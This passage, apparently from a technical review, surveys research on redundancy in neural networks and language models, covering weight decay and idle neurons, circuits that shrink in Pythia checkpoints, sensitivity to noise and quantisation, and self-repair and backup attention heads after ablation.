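With AdamW, only 0.9% of neurons were nearly unused, and the loss was lower still, at 1.330. That run used a decay strength of 0.1, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as the typical value for training large language models with AdamW. Language models trained this way should therefore have few idle MLP neurons of the kind that coupled decay produces. If engineers can still remove much of such a model, the removable parts are more likely to be duplicates, pieces of distributed computations, or components that matter only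 for inputs outside the test.

This inference has limits. The model was tiny by current standards and trained on a narrow kind of text. The count included only neurons with small outgoing weights, so it would have missed neurons that have normal weights but almost never activate. It also excluded attention heads.

Decoupled decay can still leave neurons idle if the gradients become small enough. Adam adds a tiny constant, ε, to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Normally ε makes no difference, but if a neuron's gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam no longer scales them up fully and the decay can dominate again. This happened in an addition transformer with 4,096 MLP neurons when the researchers trained it with AdamW and applied decay to every parameter, including those of the normalisation layers. Participation was 0.61, compared with 0.82 when they applied decay only to the weight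 matrices, which they describe as the usual practice in current code.

The per-neuron condition is also a less complete explanation in this case. If it were the whole explanation, equalising the gradients while keeping each neuron's ratio of gradient to ε constant should have left participation at 0.61. Participation instead rose to 0.82, compared with 0.99 when the gradients were equalised without keeping that ratio constant.

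### Equal features, different compressibility

The size of the starting weights can also affect how much of a network can be removed. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 113. They multiplied the random starting weights by different factors and kept the training data, architecture and regularisation the same. Larger starting weights led to grokking, while smaller ones led to "steady learning", in which test accuracy rose without a long delay.

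Both kinds of network learned the circular method, with neurons specialised in single frequencies to a similar degree. They differed in how many weights the researchers could remove. To measure this, Manning-Coe and colleagues set a growing share of each layer's smallest weights to zero and averaged the accuracy over all shares from none to all. If this average is a, compressibility is

c = 1/(1 − a).

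An average accuracy of 0.8 gives a compressibility of 5, and one of 0.9 gives 10.

Compressibility hardly depended on the starting weights in the networks that grokked, but in those that learned steadily, smaller starting weights increased both compressibility and training loss. With ten times the usual weight decay and small starting weights, the researchers could remove 95% of the weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. These networks were about five times as compressible as those that grokked. They were also close to failure, with neurons much less specialised in single frequencies, and a further 30% increase in weight decay stopped the networks from learning at all.

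A delayed cleanup therefore does not necessarily leave a network with the least spare structure. However, the advantage of steady learning disappeared when the researchers used training batches of 200 examples instead of 64, and it did not appear in a second task, in which networks classified simulated magnets as ordered or disordered.

In the networks that grokked addition, compressibility peaked just after test accuracy rose, at 67% above its final level, then fell as the neurons became more specialised in single frequencies. Continued training therefore did not steadily reduce the number of weights that mattered. In the networks of Sager and colleagues, participation changed little after grokking, but participation concerns whole neurons and compressibility concerns individual weights, so the two need not change together.

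### How weight decay can produce both idle neurons and clones

In the addition networks, weight decay left about a third of the neurons idle. In the image classifiers of Doimo and colleagues, clones, which are groups of neurons that could each replace the whole layer, formed only with weight decay. Weight decay thus seems to concentrate the computation in fewer neurons in the addition networks but spread it across more of them in the image classifiers.

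These findings are compatible because the effect of decay on a neuron depends on how strongly the loss gradient counteracts it. If the gradient is too weak, the neuron shrinks. If several neurons carry the same information and the gradient is strong enough for each, decay need not remove any of them. A single neuron would incur the same weight penalty as its balanced copies, and when the next layer reads from existing copies, weighting them equally minimises the penalty. One layer can therefore contain both idle neurons and useful copies. In the standard addition network, participation was 0.89 among the neurons that were not nearly unused, so they contributed fairly evenly.

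Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, rescales each neuron's activity separately over a batch of examples. When Sager and colleagues used it in the addition network, participation rose from 0.61 to 0.81, and the number of nearly unused neurons fell by about half. Image classifiers with batch normalisation may therefore lose fewer neurons to weight decay, leaving more that can form clones. A direct test would vary only the weight decay and count both idle neurons and clones in the same networks.

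Both effects appeared after the networks had fitted their training data. By then the gradients of the loss are small, so even mild weight decay can reorganise the network. Neuron condensation also occurs after fitting. The idle neurons in the addition networks became idle only as weight decay removed surplus weight, so calling them leftovers does not mean they were idle from the start. Weight decay can shrink a neuron's weights to almost nothing but cannot remove the neuron from the architecture, so reducing surplus weight can increase the number of idle neurons.

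## Language models followed through pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during pretraining, so researchers can measure the same network at many points. These measurements do not show a steady loss of redundancy. The circuit for a particular task often shrinks, but models also tend to become less tolerant of damage, especially once the learning rate falls, and attention becomes more redundant by one measure.

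### A circuit that shrinks after the model has learned the task

Yao and colleagues tracked subject-verb agreement through the training of eleven models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Ten were versions of pythia-410m (410 million parameters) trained with different random seeds, and one was pythia-1b (1 billion parameters).

The test used pairs of openings such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". A model passed a pair only if it gave "is" the higher probability after the first and "are" the higher probability after the second. At step 512 of 143,000, every model passed fewer than 2% of the pairs, because all of them gave singular verbs the higher probability whatever the subject. The models had learned agreement by step 2,000, within the first 2% of training, when the median pythia-410m model passed 96.9% of the pairs and pythia-1b passed 99.0%. By the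 end of training, these figures had fallen to 91.7% and 94.8%.

The researchers' necessity and sufficiency scores are based on the agreement gap, the average log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. Let G be this gap in the intact model, and let G′ be the same difference when the subject has the other number, which makes it negative. If G(avg) and G(swap) are the gaps that remain after averaging or swapping the activity of a group of neurons, then

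necessity = (G − G(avg)) / G

sufficiency = (G − G(swap)) / (G − G′).

In the final pythia-1b model, G is 3.48 and G′ is −3.48. A group of neurons therefore reaches 50% on both measures if averaging its activity at least halves the gap and swapping its activity removes the gap.

At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked all MLP neurons by their estimated contribution at the subject noun. They then estimated k50, the number of top-ranked neurons needed to pass the 50% threshold.

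| Model | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-1b | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| pythia-410m, seed 6 | 569 | 198 | 109 | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| pythia-410m, seed 5 | 477 | 319 | 311 | 178 | 58 | 29 |
| pythia-410m, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| pythia-410m, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| pythia-410m, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

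*k50 for six of the eleven models.*

All eleven models ended with a smaller k50 than they had at step 2,000. In the pythia-410m models, apart from seeds 3 and 4, whose training suffered setbacks, k50 fell from between 345 and 766 neurons to between 6 and 58.

The decline was sometimes uneven. The count for pythia-1b fell to 21, rose to 41 and ended at 31, and the count for seed 9 more than doubled after its low point. Some of this may be measurement error, because the researchers tested only group sizes that were powers of two and estimated the values between them. Pythia-1b's circuit shrank mainly by losing neurons rather than replacing them, since all 21 of its neurons at step 18,000 had been among the 42 at step 8,000. Of those 21, 18 were still in the final circuit.

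Agreement began as a distributed computation and became more concentrated. The experiment measured only agreement, so it does not show that the hundreds of neurons that stopped contributing became idle. They may still serve other tasks or have taken on new ones.

Some of the computation may also have moved to another part of the model. With a threshold of 70% instead of 50%, pythia-1b's count rose again at the end of training. Yao and colleagues suggest that the final model relies more on neurons that k50 does not count, those at the position where the model predicts the verb.

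### What happened after loss spikes

Seeds 3 and 4 had loss spikes (sudden large increases in the training loss), and their k50 rose sharply at the same points, around steps 83,000 and 123,000. None of the 12 neurons in seed 3's circuit at step 50,000 was in its final circuit of 30 neurons, and only one of the 35 in seed 4's circuit at that step was in its final circuit of 255.

In seeds 3 and 4, a small circuit gave way to a larger one made of different neurons. Seed 3 kept its ability to make verbs agree, and its new circuit shrank during the rest of training, as the first one had. Seed 4 lost much of the ability and relearned it, but had little training left for its new circuit to shrink. The repeated shrinkage in seed 3 suggests that something in the training process favours smaller circuits, and that the original shrinkage was not just a consequence of the random starting weights.

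The spikes are also relevant to the "natural dropout" that McGrath and colleagues proposed, in which accidents during training favour networks that can compensate. In seed 3, the model kept a behaviour through a spike that replaced the neurons behind it. But Yao and colleagues did not test whether backup components took over during the spike or the model built a new circuit afterwards.

### Changes of attention head

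To predict the correct verb form, a model needs information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Attention heads carry this information from the noun to the position where the model predicts the verb. Yao and colleagues scored each head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

| Head in pythia-1b | Step 2,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 7 | 49% | 43% | 25% | 9% | 4% |
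| Layer 15, head 2 | 31% | 18% | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| Layer 13, head 7 | – | 22% | 41% | 55% | 67% |

*The dash marks a head that was not among the top five.*

The main route moved from an attention head in layer 15 to one in layer 13 over tens of thousands of steps, while the model kept choosing the right verbs. Early in training, most of the important neurons sent information to the layer 15 head or read from it. Later they worked with both heads, and finally with the layer 13 head. During the transition, the model had two partly overlapping routes, a temporary redundancy that a test at the end of training would miss.

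Among the pythia-410m models, the leading head changed in six of the ten seeds, and the set of the top three heads changed in all ten. The leading head's score fell between step 2,000 and the end of training in eight of the ten. In seed 8, for example, the original leading head scored 85% and the head that eventually replaced it scored 49%. In these models, agreement came to depend on fewer neurons at the subject but usually less on any single head. The leading head became more important only in pythia-1b and two of the smaller models.

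### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the final pythia-1b model, Yao and colleagues built a smaller circuit by hand. They started with 21 neurons, most of which they had found with the ranking method, and removed the three that mattered least. The final circuit had ten neurons at the subject, the layer 13 head, and eight neurons at the verb's position. The subject neurons respond strongly to plural nouns. Some of the eight later neurons make the correct verb more likely, while others make it less likely.

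Averaging the activity of this circuit reduced the agreement gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Swapping its activity changed the gap to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%. The researchers ran the same tests on the head and every neuron in the layers and positions they considered, which included about 6,000 times as many neurons. Necessity was then 83% and sufficiency was 88%. The small circuit also worked on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%.

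This does not mean that agreement needs only 18 neurons. The comparison leaves out the first layer's MLP block, because disabling it harms the whole model. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about grammatical number, and the circuit fails when an adverb comes before the verb. The researchers chose the circuit's components partly by judgement and do not claim that it is minimal or complete.

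### Possible causes of the shrinkage

Yao and colleagues suggest that the first circuit forms by chance from whatever features are useful, and then acts as a scaffold for a more specialised one. They do not explain why the circuits shrink.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), supports the first part of this suggestion. They studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size, and found the checkpoint at which each model first completed a given prompt correctly. This checkpoint varied widely between seeds. They then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from that checkpoint into the one before it. Copying more heads recovered more of the new ability, so the ability had appeared across several heads at once.

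Those heads were not necessarily redundant. For example, a model needed two heads to repeat an earlier sequence, one to attend to the previous token and another to copy. Baherwani and colleagues also found that transformers with more heads learned artificial attention tasks more efficiently. Some redundancy may therefore arise because extra heads help a model learn, even if it needs fewer of them afterwards.

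The shrinkage resembles the cleanup phase of grokking, which depends on weight decay or another form of regularisation. But in grokking the early circuit fails on new examples, whereas the early agreement circuit already handled sentences that had not been used to find it. The researchers did not vary the weight decay, so its role is unknown. A fall in the learning rate at the end of training cannot be the main cause of the shrinkage, because k50 in pythia-1b had already dropped from 555 to 21 in the first eighth.

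### Other circuits and coarser measurements

An earlier study of Pythia found no general shrinkage during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed four tasks over 300 billion tokens in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they looked for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance on the task. Larger models had larger circuits, but during training circuit size could stay the same or fluctuate considerably, with no clear pattern.

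One of the four tasks was subject-verb agreement, but the two studies' results are compatible because Tigges and colleagues counted attention heads and whole MLP blocks, not individual neurons. If a block uses 500 neurons for agreement at one checkpoint and ten at a later one, it counts as one part both times. A circuit can therefore come to use far fewer neurons without losing any of the parts they counted.

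Both studies found that attention heads change roles while the model's behaviour remains stable. Tigges and colleagues examined this most closely in indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave a book to" with "Ann". Several heads find the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. In a model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over its role, and the model's overall method stayed the same.

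Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, in which other components compensate for a lost one, may help keep behaviour stable, but they did not test this. When one component replaces another during training, this is weaker evidence of redundancy than a backup that responds at once, because training can adjust the replacement over billions of tokens, while a backup responds using only the weights it already has.

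The same task can depend on different heads in different models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that IOI in Pythia 1B depends mainly on heads that attend to the previous token. Disabling them lowers accuracy by 82 percentage points, while disabling the heads that look like name movers raises it by 7. The model also has a redundant pathway in its late layers. In OLMo 1B, disabling the previous-token heads slightly helps, and the task depends on a group of late heads instead. A change seen in one model's circuit during training may therefore not occur in other models.

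### When a circuit seems to become less necessary

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured circuits at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. Eight came from the main stage of training, which used about 4 trillion tokens. The other two came from different versions of the annealing stage that followed, in which the learning rate fell while the model trained on about 51 billion tokens of selected data.

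For each IOI example, the researchers listed the 30% of heads and MLP blocks that contributed most, and kept the components that appeared on at least 95% of the lists. They compared the effect of disabling this circuit with the effect of disabling a random set of other components, with the same numbers of heads and blocks:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

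From 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, the IOI circuit's necessity was between 50% and 70%. After annealing it was between 9% and 13%. The model may have acquired backups for the circuit, but necessity would also fall if disabling the random set did more damage than before. Suppose that the intact model is 90% accurate and that disabling the circuit lowers this to 20%. Necessity is 61% if disabling the random set leaves accuracy at 75%, but 11% if it leaves accuracy at 30%, even though disabling the circuit does the same damage in both cases.

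OLMo-2-1B has only 272 heads and MLP blocks, and Li and Subramani warn that removing even a few at random can substantially reduce performance. On a multiple-choice task about colours, removing a random set from the annealed models cut accuracy from 93–98% to 38–63%, while removing the circuit cut it to 28–30%. The low necessity on IOI may likewise mean that the whole model has become fragile, which would be nearly the opposite of redundancy.

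The circuit also changed. In shorter lists of the top 10% of components, those common to nearly all IOI examples made up 19–26% of each list for most of the main stage, but only 7% after annealing. If the model used more varied components across examples, a circuit made of the common ones would cover less of the computation. Annealing changed both the learning rate and the data, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

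Another result from OLMo-2 1B shows no sign of backups forming during the main stage. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a task in which the model uses labels that recur in its prompt. Disabling the same sixteen heads, which detect repeated tokens, removed the model's preference for giving a label at all six checkpoints tested, from 21 billion to 4 trillion tokens. The test did not include the annealing stage.

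### When attention becomes more predictable

*Learning to Forget Attention* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) reports that attention redundancy rose while a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters was trained from scratch. The paper's measure of redundancy was 0.52 at step 10,000, 0.67 at step 50,000, 0.71 at step 100,000 and 0.72 at step 300,000.

The measure depends on a linear probe, which tries to predict an attention block's output from the residual stream just before the block. If a is the real output and â is the prediction, redundancy is

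R = 1 − ‖a − â‖ / ‖a‖.

A value of 1 means the probe predicts the output perfectly, and 0.72 means the error's length is 28% of the output's.

This is close to the definition of a duplicate unit, since it tests how far the output is a linear combination of activity already in the model. But attention may not be removable even if its output is predictable, because nothing else in the model performs the probe's calculation. Replacing attention with the probe would be a fairer test, since the probe takes less compute, but Shihab and colleagues report neither that test nor simple removal for GPT-2.

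Redundancy can also be high when the probe misses important information. An attention block might always add the same vector of length 10, plus a perpendicular part of length 1 that depends on the earlier text. A probe that learns only the constant part would then have an error of 1 and give a redundancy of about 0.9, despite missing everything that depends on the text. Heads with a large, nearly constant output may be common. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, Li and Subramani found a head that gave 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text.

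The rise may also occur because early layers bring more context into the residual stream as training continues, which would make later attention easier to predict. The layers could be duplicating each other's work, or later heads could be usefully refining what earlier ones found.

The evidence comes from one small model, and most of the increase occurred before step 50,000. Shihab and colleagues use this evidence to motivate their own architecture, and they report one of its main efficiency measures as 0.019 in one table and 0.04 in another. Their result is reasonable evidence that training doesn't necessarily make attention less predictable, but weak evidence that a growing share of attention is dispensable.

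### Longer training and sensitivity to damage

Another way to look for redundancy is to change all of a model's weights slightly and measure how much worse it performs. If training uses up spare capacity, the same change should reduce performance more later in training.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, training them further on a small, specialised dataset to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as pretraining went on. After fine-tuning, however, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% worse on a test of instruction-following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several standard tests. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

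These checkpoints came from one training run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had a lower learning rate as well as more training. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained small models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. Each run used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually, stretched to the length of the run so that every model finished at a rate of zero.

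They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer the pretraining, the more the noise raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. At first, the benefit of extra pretraining outweighed the greater sensitivity, but beyond a certain point, more pretraining made the disturbed model worse. This point came earlier when the disturbance was larger.

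Choosing the best learning rate for each fine-tuning task did not always prevent the decline. A lower rate protected the model's existing abilities but could stop it from learning the new task well.

Springer and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple linear network of two layers, each of width d. The network learns the features of its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the ordinary loss by σ². It also requires larger weights, which magnify the effect of noise. If the noise on each weight has variance γ², this adds 2dγ²σ to the loss, so the disturbed network's loss changes by

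2dγ²σ − σ².

If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Weak features, which the network learns last, are therefore worth having only if nothing disturbs the weights. In this model, training does use up slack, because directions in weight space that the network did not need early on come to hold weak features, and damaging those directions starts to raise the loss.

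### Quantisation and the learning rate

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, reach a different conclusion using another kind of disturbance, quantisation, which saves memory by rounding each weight so that it can be stored with fewer bits. They measured the resulting error as the relative increase in loss, so a model whose loss rises from 2.0 to 2.1 has an error of 5%.

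The first measurements used checkpoints of existing models. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. Its error when quantized to 4 bits rose quickly at the beginning, then stayed roughly level until the learning rate began to fall, when it rose sharply to well above any earlier value. In the OLMo-2 models, the error rose gradually under the cosine schedule of the main stage and steeply during annealing. The IOI circuit of OLMo-2-1B also seemed to become less necessary during annealing, and the rise in error supports the suspicion that the model had become more fragile.

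The researchers then trained their own 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens. They kept the learning rate constant and, at several points, copied the model and lowered the copy's learning rate to finish its training. The finished copies had similar errors at 4 bits, whether they were trained on about 10 billion tokens or 100 billion.

Earlier researchers had concluded that quantisation does more harm to models trained on more data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reproduced that result with cosine learning-rate schedules. When they held the rate constant and then decayed it, the quantisation error grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter one. They conclude that the learning-rate schedule, rather than the amount of data, was the main cause of the earlier trend.

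| | Springer and colleagues | Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained for the test | 15–90 million parameters | 70 and 160 million parameters |
| Training length | 4–128 billion tokens | Up to 100 billion tokens |
| Learning rate | Cosine decline to zero, stretched to fit each run | Constant, then a decline; cosine for comparison |
| Disturbance | Random noise of fixed size; fine-tuning | Rounding to 3 or 4 bits |
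| Effect of longer training | Sensitivity rises steadily | Little or no rise with a constant rate before the decline; a clear rise with cosine |

The two studies agree about cosine schedules. Springer and colleagues ended all their models at the same learning rate, but a longer cosine run also spends more steps at very low rates, so their design does not fully separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the schedule. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues separated the two more cleanly, but they did not test random noise or fine-tuning with that separation. The disturbances also differ, because quantisation adjusts its rounding to the range of the weights, while the noise had a fixed size.

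Model size may explain some of the remaining difference. A model with 30 million parameters trained on 128 billion tokens gets about 4,300 tokens per parameter, compared with 625 for a model with 160 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. OLMo-1B became harder to fine-tune and OLMo-7B did not, and OLMo-1B had trained on far more tokens per parameter. This would fit the idea that small models gradually lose spare capacity when they train for very long. But SmolLM3 trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter before its learning rate fell, and its quantisation error stayed roughly level.

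The learning rate could affect tolerance because a high rate moves the weights far at each step, so training can settle only in regions where such moves do little harm. When the rate falls, the model can move into a narrower region with a lower loss. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the curvature of the loss, which measures how steeply it rises around the current weights, stayed fairly stable at a constant rate and increased as the rate fell. Higher peak learning rates led to lower curvature and lower quantisation error. Stronger weight decay also reduced the error, but by less.

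A high learning rate therefore selects for networks that tolerate small changes in their weights. This pressure weakens towards the end of most training runs, and it does not necessarily favour backup components.

### Whether slack is used up, moved or measured differently

Running out of spare capacity does not easily explain why models suddenly become more fragile during annealing. In OLMo-2-1B, annealing adds only about 1% to the number of training tokens. Averaging weights also restores some of the lost tolerance to quantisation without removing what the model has learned. Averaging several annealed versions of the larger OLMo-2 models produced lower quantisation error than any single version had. For OLMo-1B, averaging checkpoints from the training run improved the model both before and after quantisation. Much of this tolerance therefore depends on the particular weights that training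 ends with.

The agreement circuits fit better with the idea that spare capacity is reused. As agreement came to need fewer neurons, the others could help with other tasks the model was learning. Each task would then use less of the network, but the network as a whole would have no more spare capacity than before. This would explain how circuits can shrink without making the model easier to damage or prune. It is still a conjecture, because Yao and colleagues followed one task and did not find out what the neurons did after they left the circuit. To test it, researchers would need to follow many tasks at once and count the neurons that serve none of them at each checkpoint.

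Differences in measurement explain much of the remaining disagreement between studies. Counting neurons can reveal shrinkage that counting MLP blocks misses, and a circuit's measured necessity can fall because random damage has become more harmful. Shihab and colleagues measured how predictable attention is, and predictability can increase while every head remains useful. The best evidence that longer pretraining itself reduces redundancy comes from the small models of Springer and colleagues, but it is not known how much of that effect would survive under a different learning-rate schedule.

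## Removing components and watching others compensate

Researchers can look for backup components in a trained model by disabling one part, running the model again without further training, and measuring how the other parts respond. Later components often make up for some of the loss. But several mechanisms can produce this recovery, and most can occur even if training did not favour robustness.

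### Measuring self-repair

Every attention head and MLP block adds a term to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate how much each one contributes directly to the logit of a given token. This is the component's *direct effect*. If nothing else changed, disabling a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, changes elsewhere must have supplied the other 0.3. The general formula is

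self-repair = change in the logit − change in the disabled component's direct effect,

which here gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The result depends partly on whether researchers replace the component's output with zeros, its average output, or its output on an unrelated text. All three can put the model in a state that no real input would produce, and zeros tend to disturb it most. The measure also works poorly for early layers, because they contribute almost nothing directly to the model's output, even though later layers may depend on them completely.

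### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the first clear case of compensation while studying how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. They replaced the output of the model's three name-mover heads with averages from sentences about unrelated names. They expected the model to fail, but the gap between the logits of the two names shrank by only 5%.

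Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads with the largest direct effects in the damaged model and called the top eight backup name movers. These heads had behaved differently from one another in the intact model. Four acted much like the name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. They thought gradient descent was unlikely to select perfectly redundant components, and noted that components are more likely to look redundant when a test covers only a small part of what a model does.

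*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured the response of these eight heads more closely. In its version of the experiment, removing the name movers reduced the gap from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the backups' combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups were therefore already helping in the intact model, and their contribution grew as the researchers removed more of the name movers.

To check that the increase mattered, the researchers removed the name movers and held the backups at the outputs they had produced in the intact model. This reduced the gap by a further 0.57. Holding eight random heads this way reduced it by 0.27 on average, though the amount varied widely. The response was also specific to the name movers. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the documented backups did not stand out from the other heads.

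### The Hydra effect and the role of dropout

Backups can form without dropout. The Chinchilla-family model in which McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect was trained without dropout or the related technique of randomly skipping layers. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout produced the backups they found, because it favours redundant components.

They tested the model on 1,209 prompts that required a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and recalculated the direct effects of the layers after it. In one example, disabling layer 18's attention block made layer 20's attention block contribute much more, while the contributions of the other attention blocks barely changed.

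Many of the late MLP blocks, by contrast, lowered the logit of the model's preferred token in the intact model and lowered it less after the damage. When the researchers disabled earlier layers, attention blocks did much of the compensating, but when they disabled layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from the MLP blocks. Compensation was also most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variation in the response. Much of the Hydra effect therefore comes from MLP blocks lowering the preferred token's logit less, rather than from new components taking over.

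Dropout can increase redundancy. In *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, Wang and Tu (2020) trained translation models with dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, then disabled their attention and feed-forward blocks one at a time. Models trained with less dropout generally had fewer blocks that they could lose without harm. Translation quality does not explain the difference, because the models with the lowest and highest rates scored almost the same (25.6 and 25.7 on BLEU, a standard measure). More training data also left fewer dispensable blocks. However, the experiment did not distinguish idle blocks from blocks that others could compensate for.

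Dropout is less likely to explain redundancy in recent language models. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that dropout rates in language processing have fallen steadily since 2012, and that the most capable models in its comparison were pretrained without dropout.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Tests on facts and names are narrow, and removing a whole layer is a large disturbance. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead disabled single attention heads in several families of models, using text of the kind the models were trained on. For most models, they used a million tokens and measured each head on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect.

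Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. The amount also varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes there was hardly any, and sometimes it more than made up for the missing head, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all of this.

They traced part of the effect to the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains is scaled up. If no other component changes, the logit changes by

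(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′. The first term is then +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. This is less than half of the head's direct effect, even though every other component's output is unchanged.

Replacing the output of one head in Pythia-160M with its output on other text shrank the residual stream on 91% of the tokens tested, and replacing it with zeros shrank the stream on all of them. Across many layers, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because the ratio is unstable for individual tokens.

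Other self-repair came from small numbers of neurons that had been counteracting the disabled head. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP block made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons responsible changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons made small changes that largely cancelled out.

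### Components that oppose the answer

A head that opposes the correct answer in one task can be useful on ordinary text. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) analysed a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of the correct name in IOI. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has just appeared. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This behaviour, called copy suppression, accounted for 77% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions across ordinary text.

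A suppressing head produces self-repair through its normal behavior. If an earlier head that copied a word is disabled, the suppressing head has less to suppress, so the word's logit recovers. In IOI, two such heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers were removed. The backup heads, by contrast, normally attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying. Once the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves.

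McDougall and colleagues do not know why suppressing heads form. The heads may correct crude copying by earlier layers, or they may prevent overconfidence, since the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Removing the direct effect of the layer 10 head turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. The researchers found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout.

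Ahmad and colleagues propose that this kind of opposition explains self-repair more generally. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers gradually varied the signal in these core neurons on a scale λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false statements) to −1 (the value for the opposite statement). They measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the correct verdict.

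For 68 of the 81 units, the contribution followed a sloping straight line,

E(λ) = c + γλ.

The slope γ was negative for 52 of the units, so they contributed more as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. If the units were a reserve that switched on only after a failure, their contributions would instead stay flat and then rise. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes the researchers checked.

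The straight lines are good evidence against a switch, but they do not rule out backups. With c = 0 and γ = −1, a unit subtracts 1 in the intact model and nothing once the signal is gone, so it has only stopped opposing the answer. With c = 0.5 and γ = −0.5, a unit contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 once the signal is gone, as a backup would. Both slopes are negative. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads of the IOI circuit, and the seven that followed the law all had negative slopes. The negative slopes alone do not show which of these heads were opposing the name movers and which were replacing them.

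### Removing several components together

Removing components together gives a clearer test of redundancy. If either of two components is enough, removing one does little damage, but removing both does far more than the two separate removals combined. In IOI, *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. The model could still do the task after losing any one block except the first, but not after losing all the blocks that follow the first.

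Geneformer, a transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, shows the opposite pattern. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to separate a layer's activity into distinct features, then selected features associated with biological processes such as cell division. He disabled them one, two and three at a time and measured the effect on features in a later layer in 200 cells.

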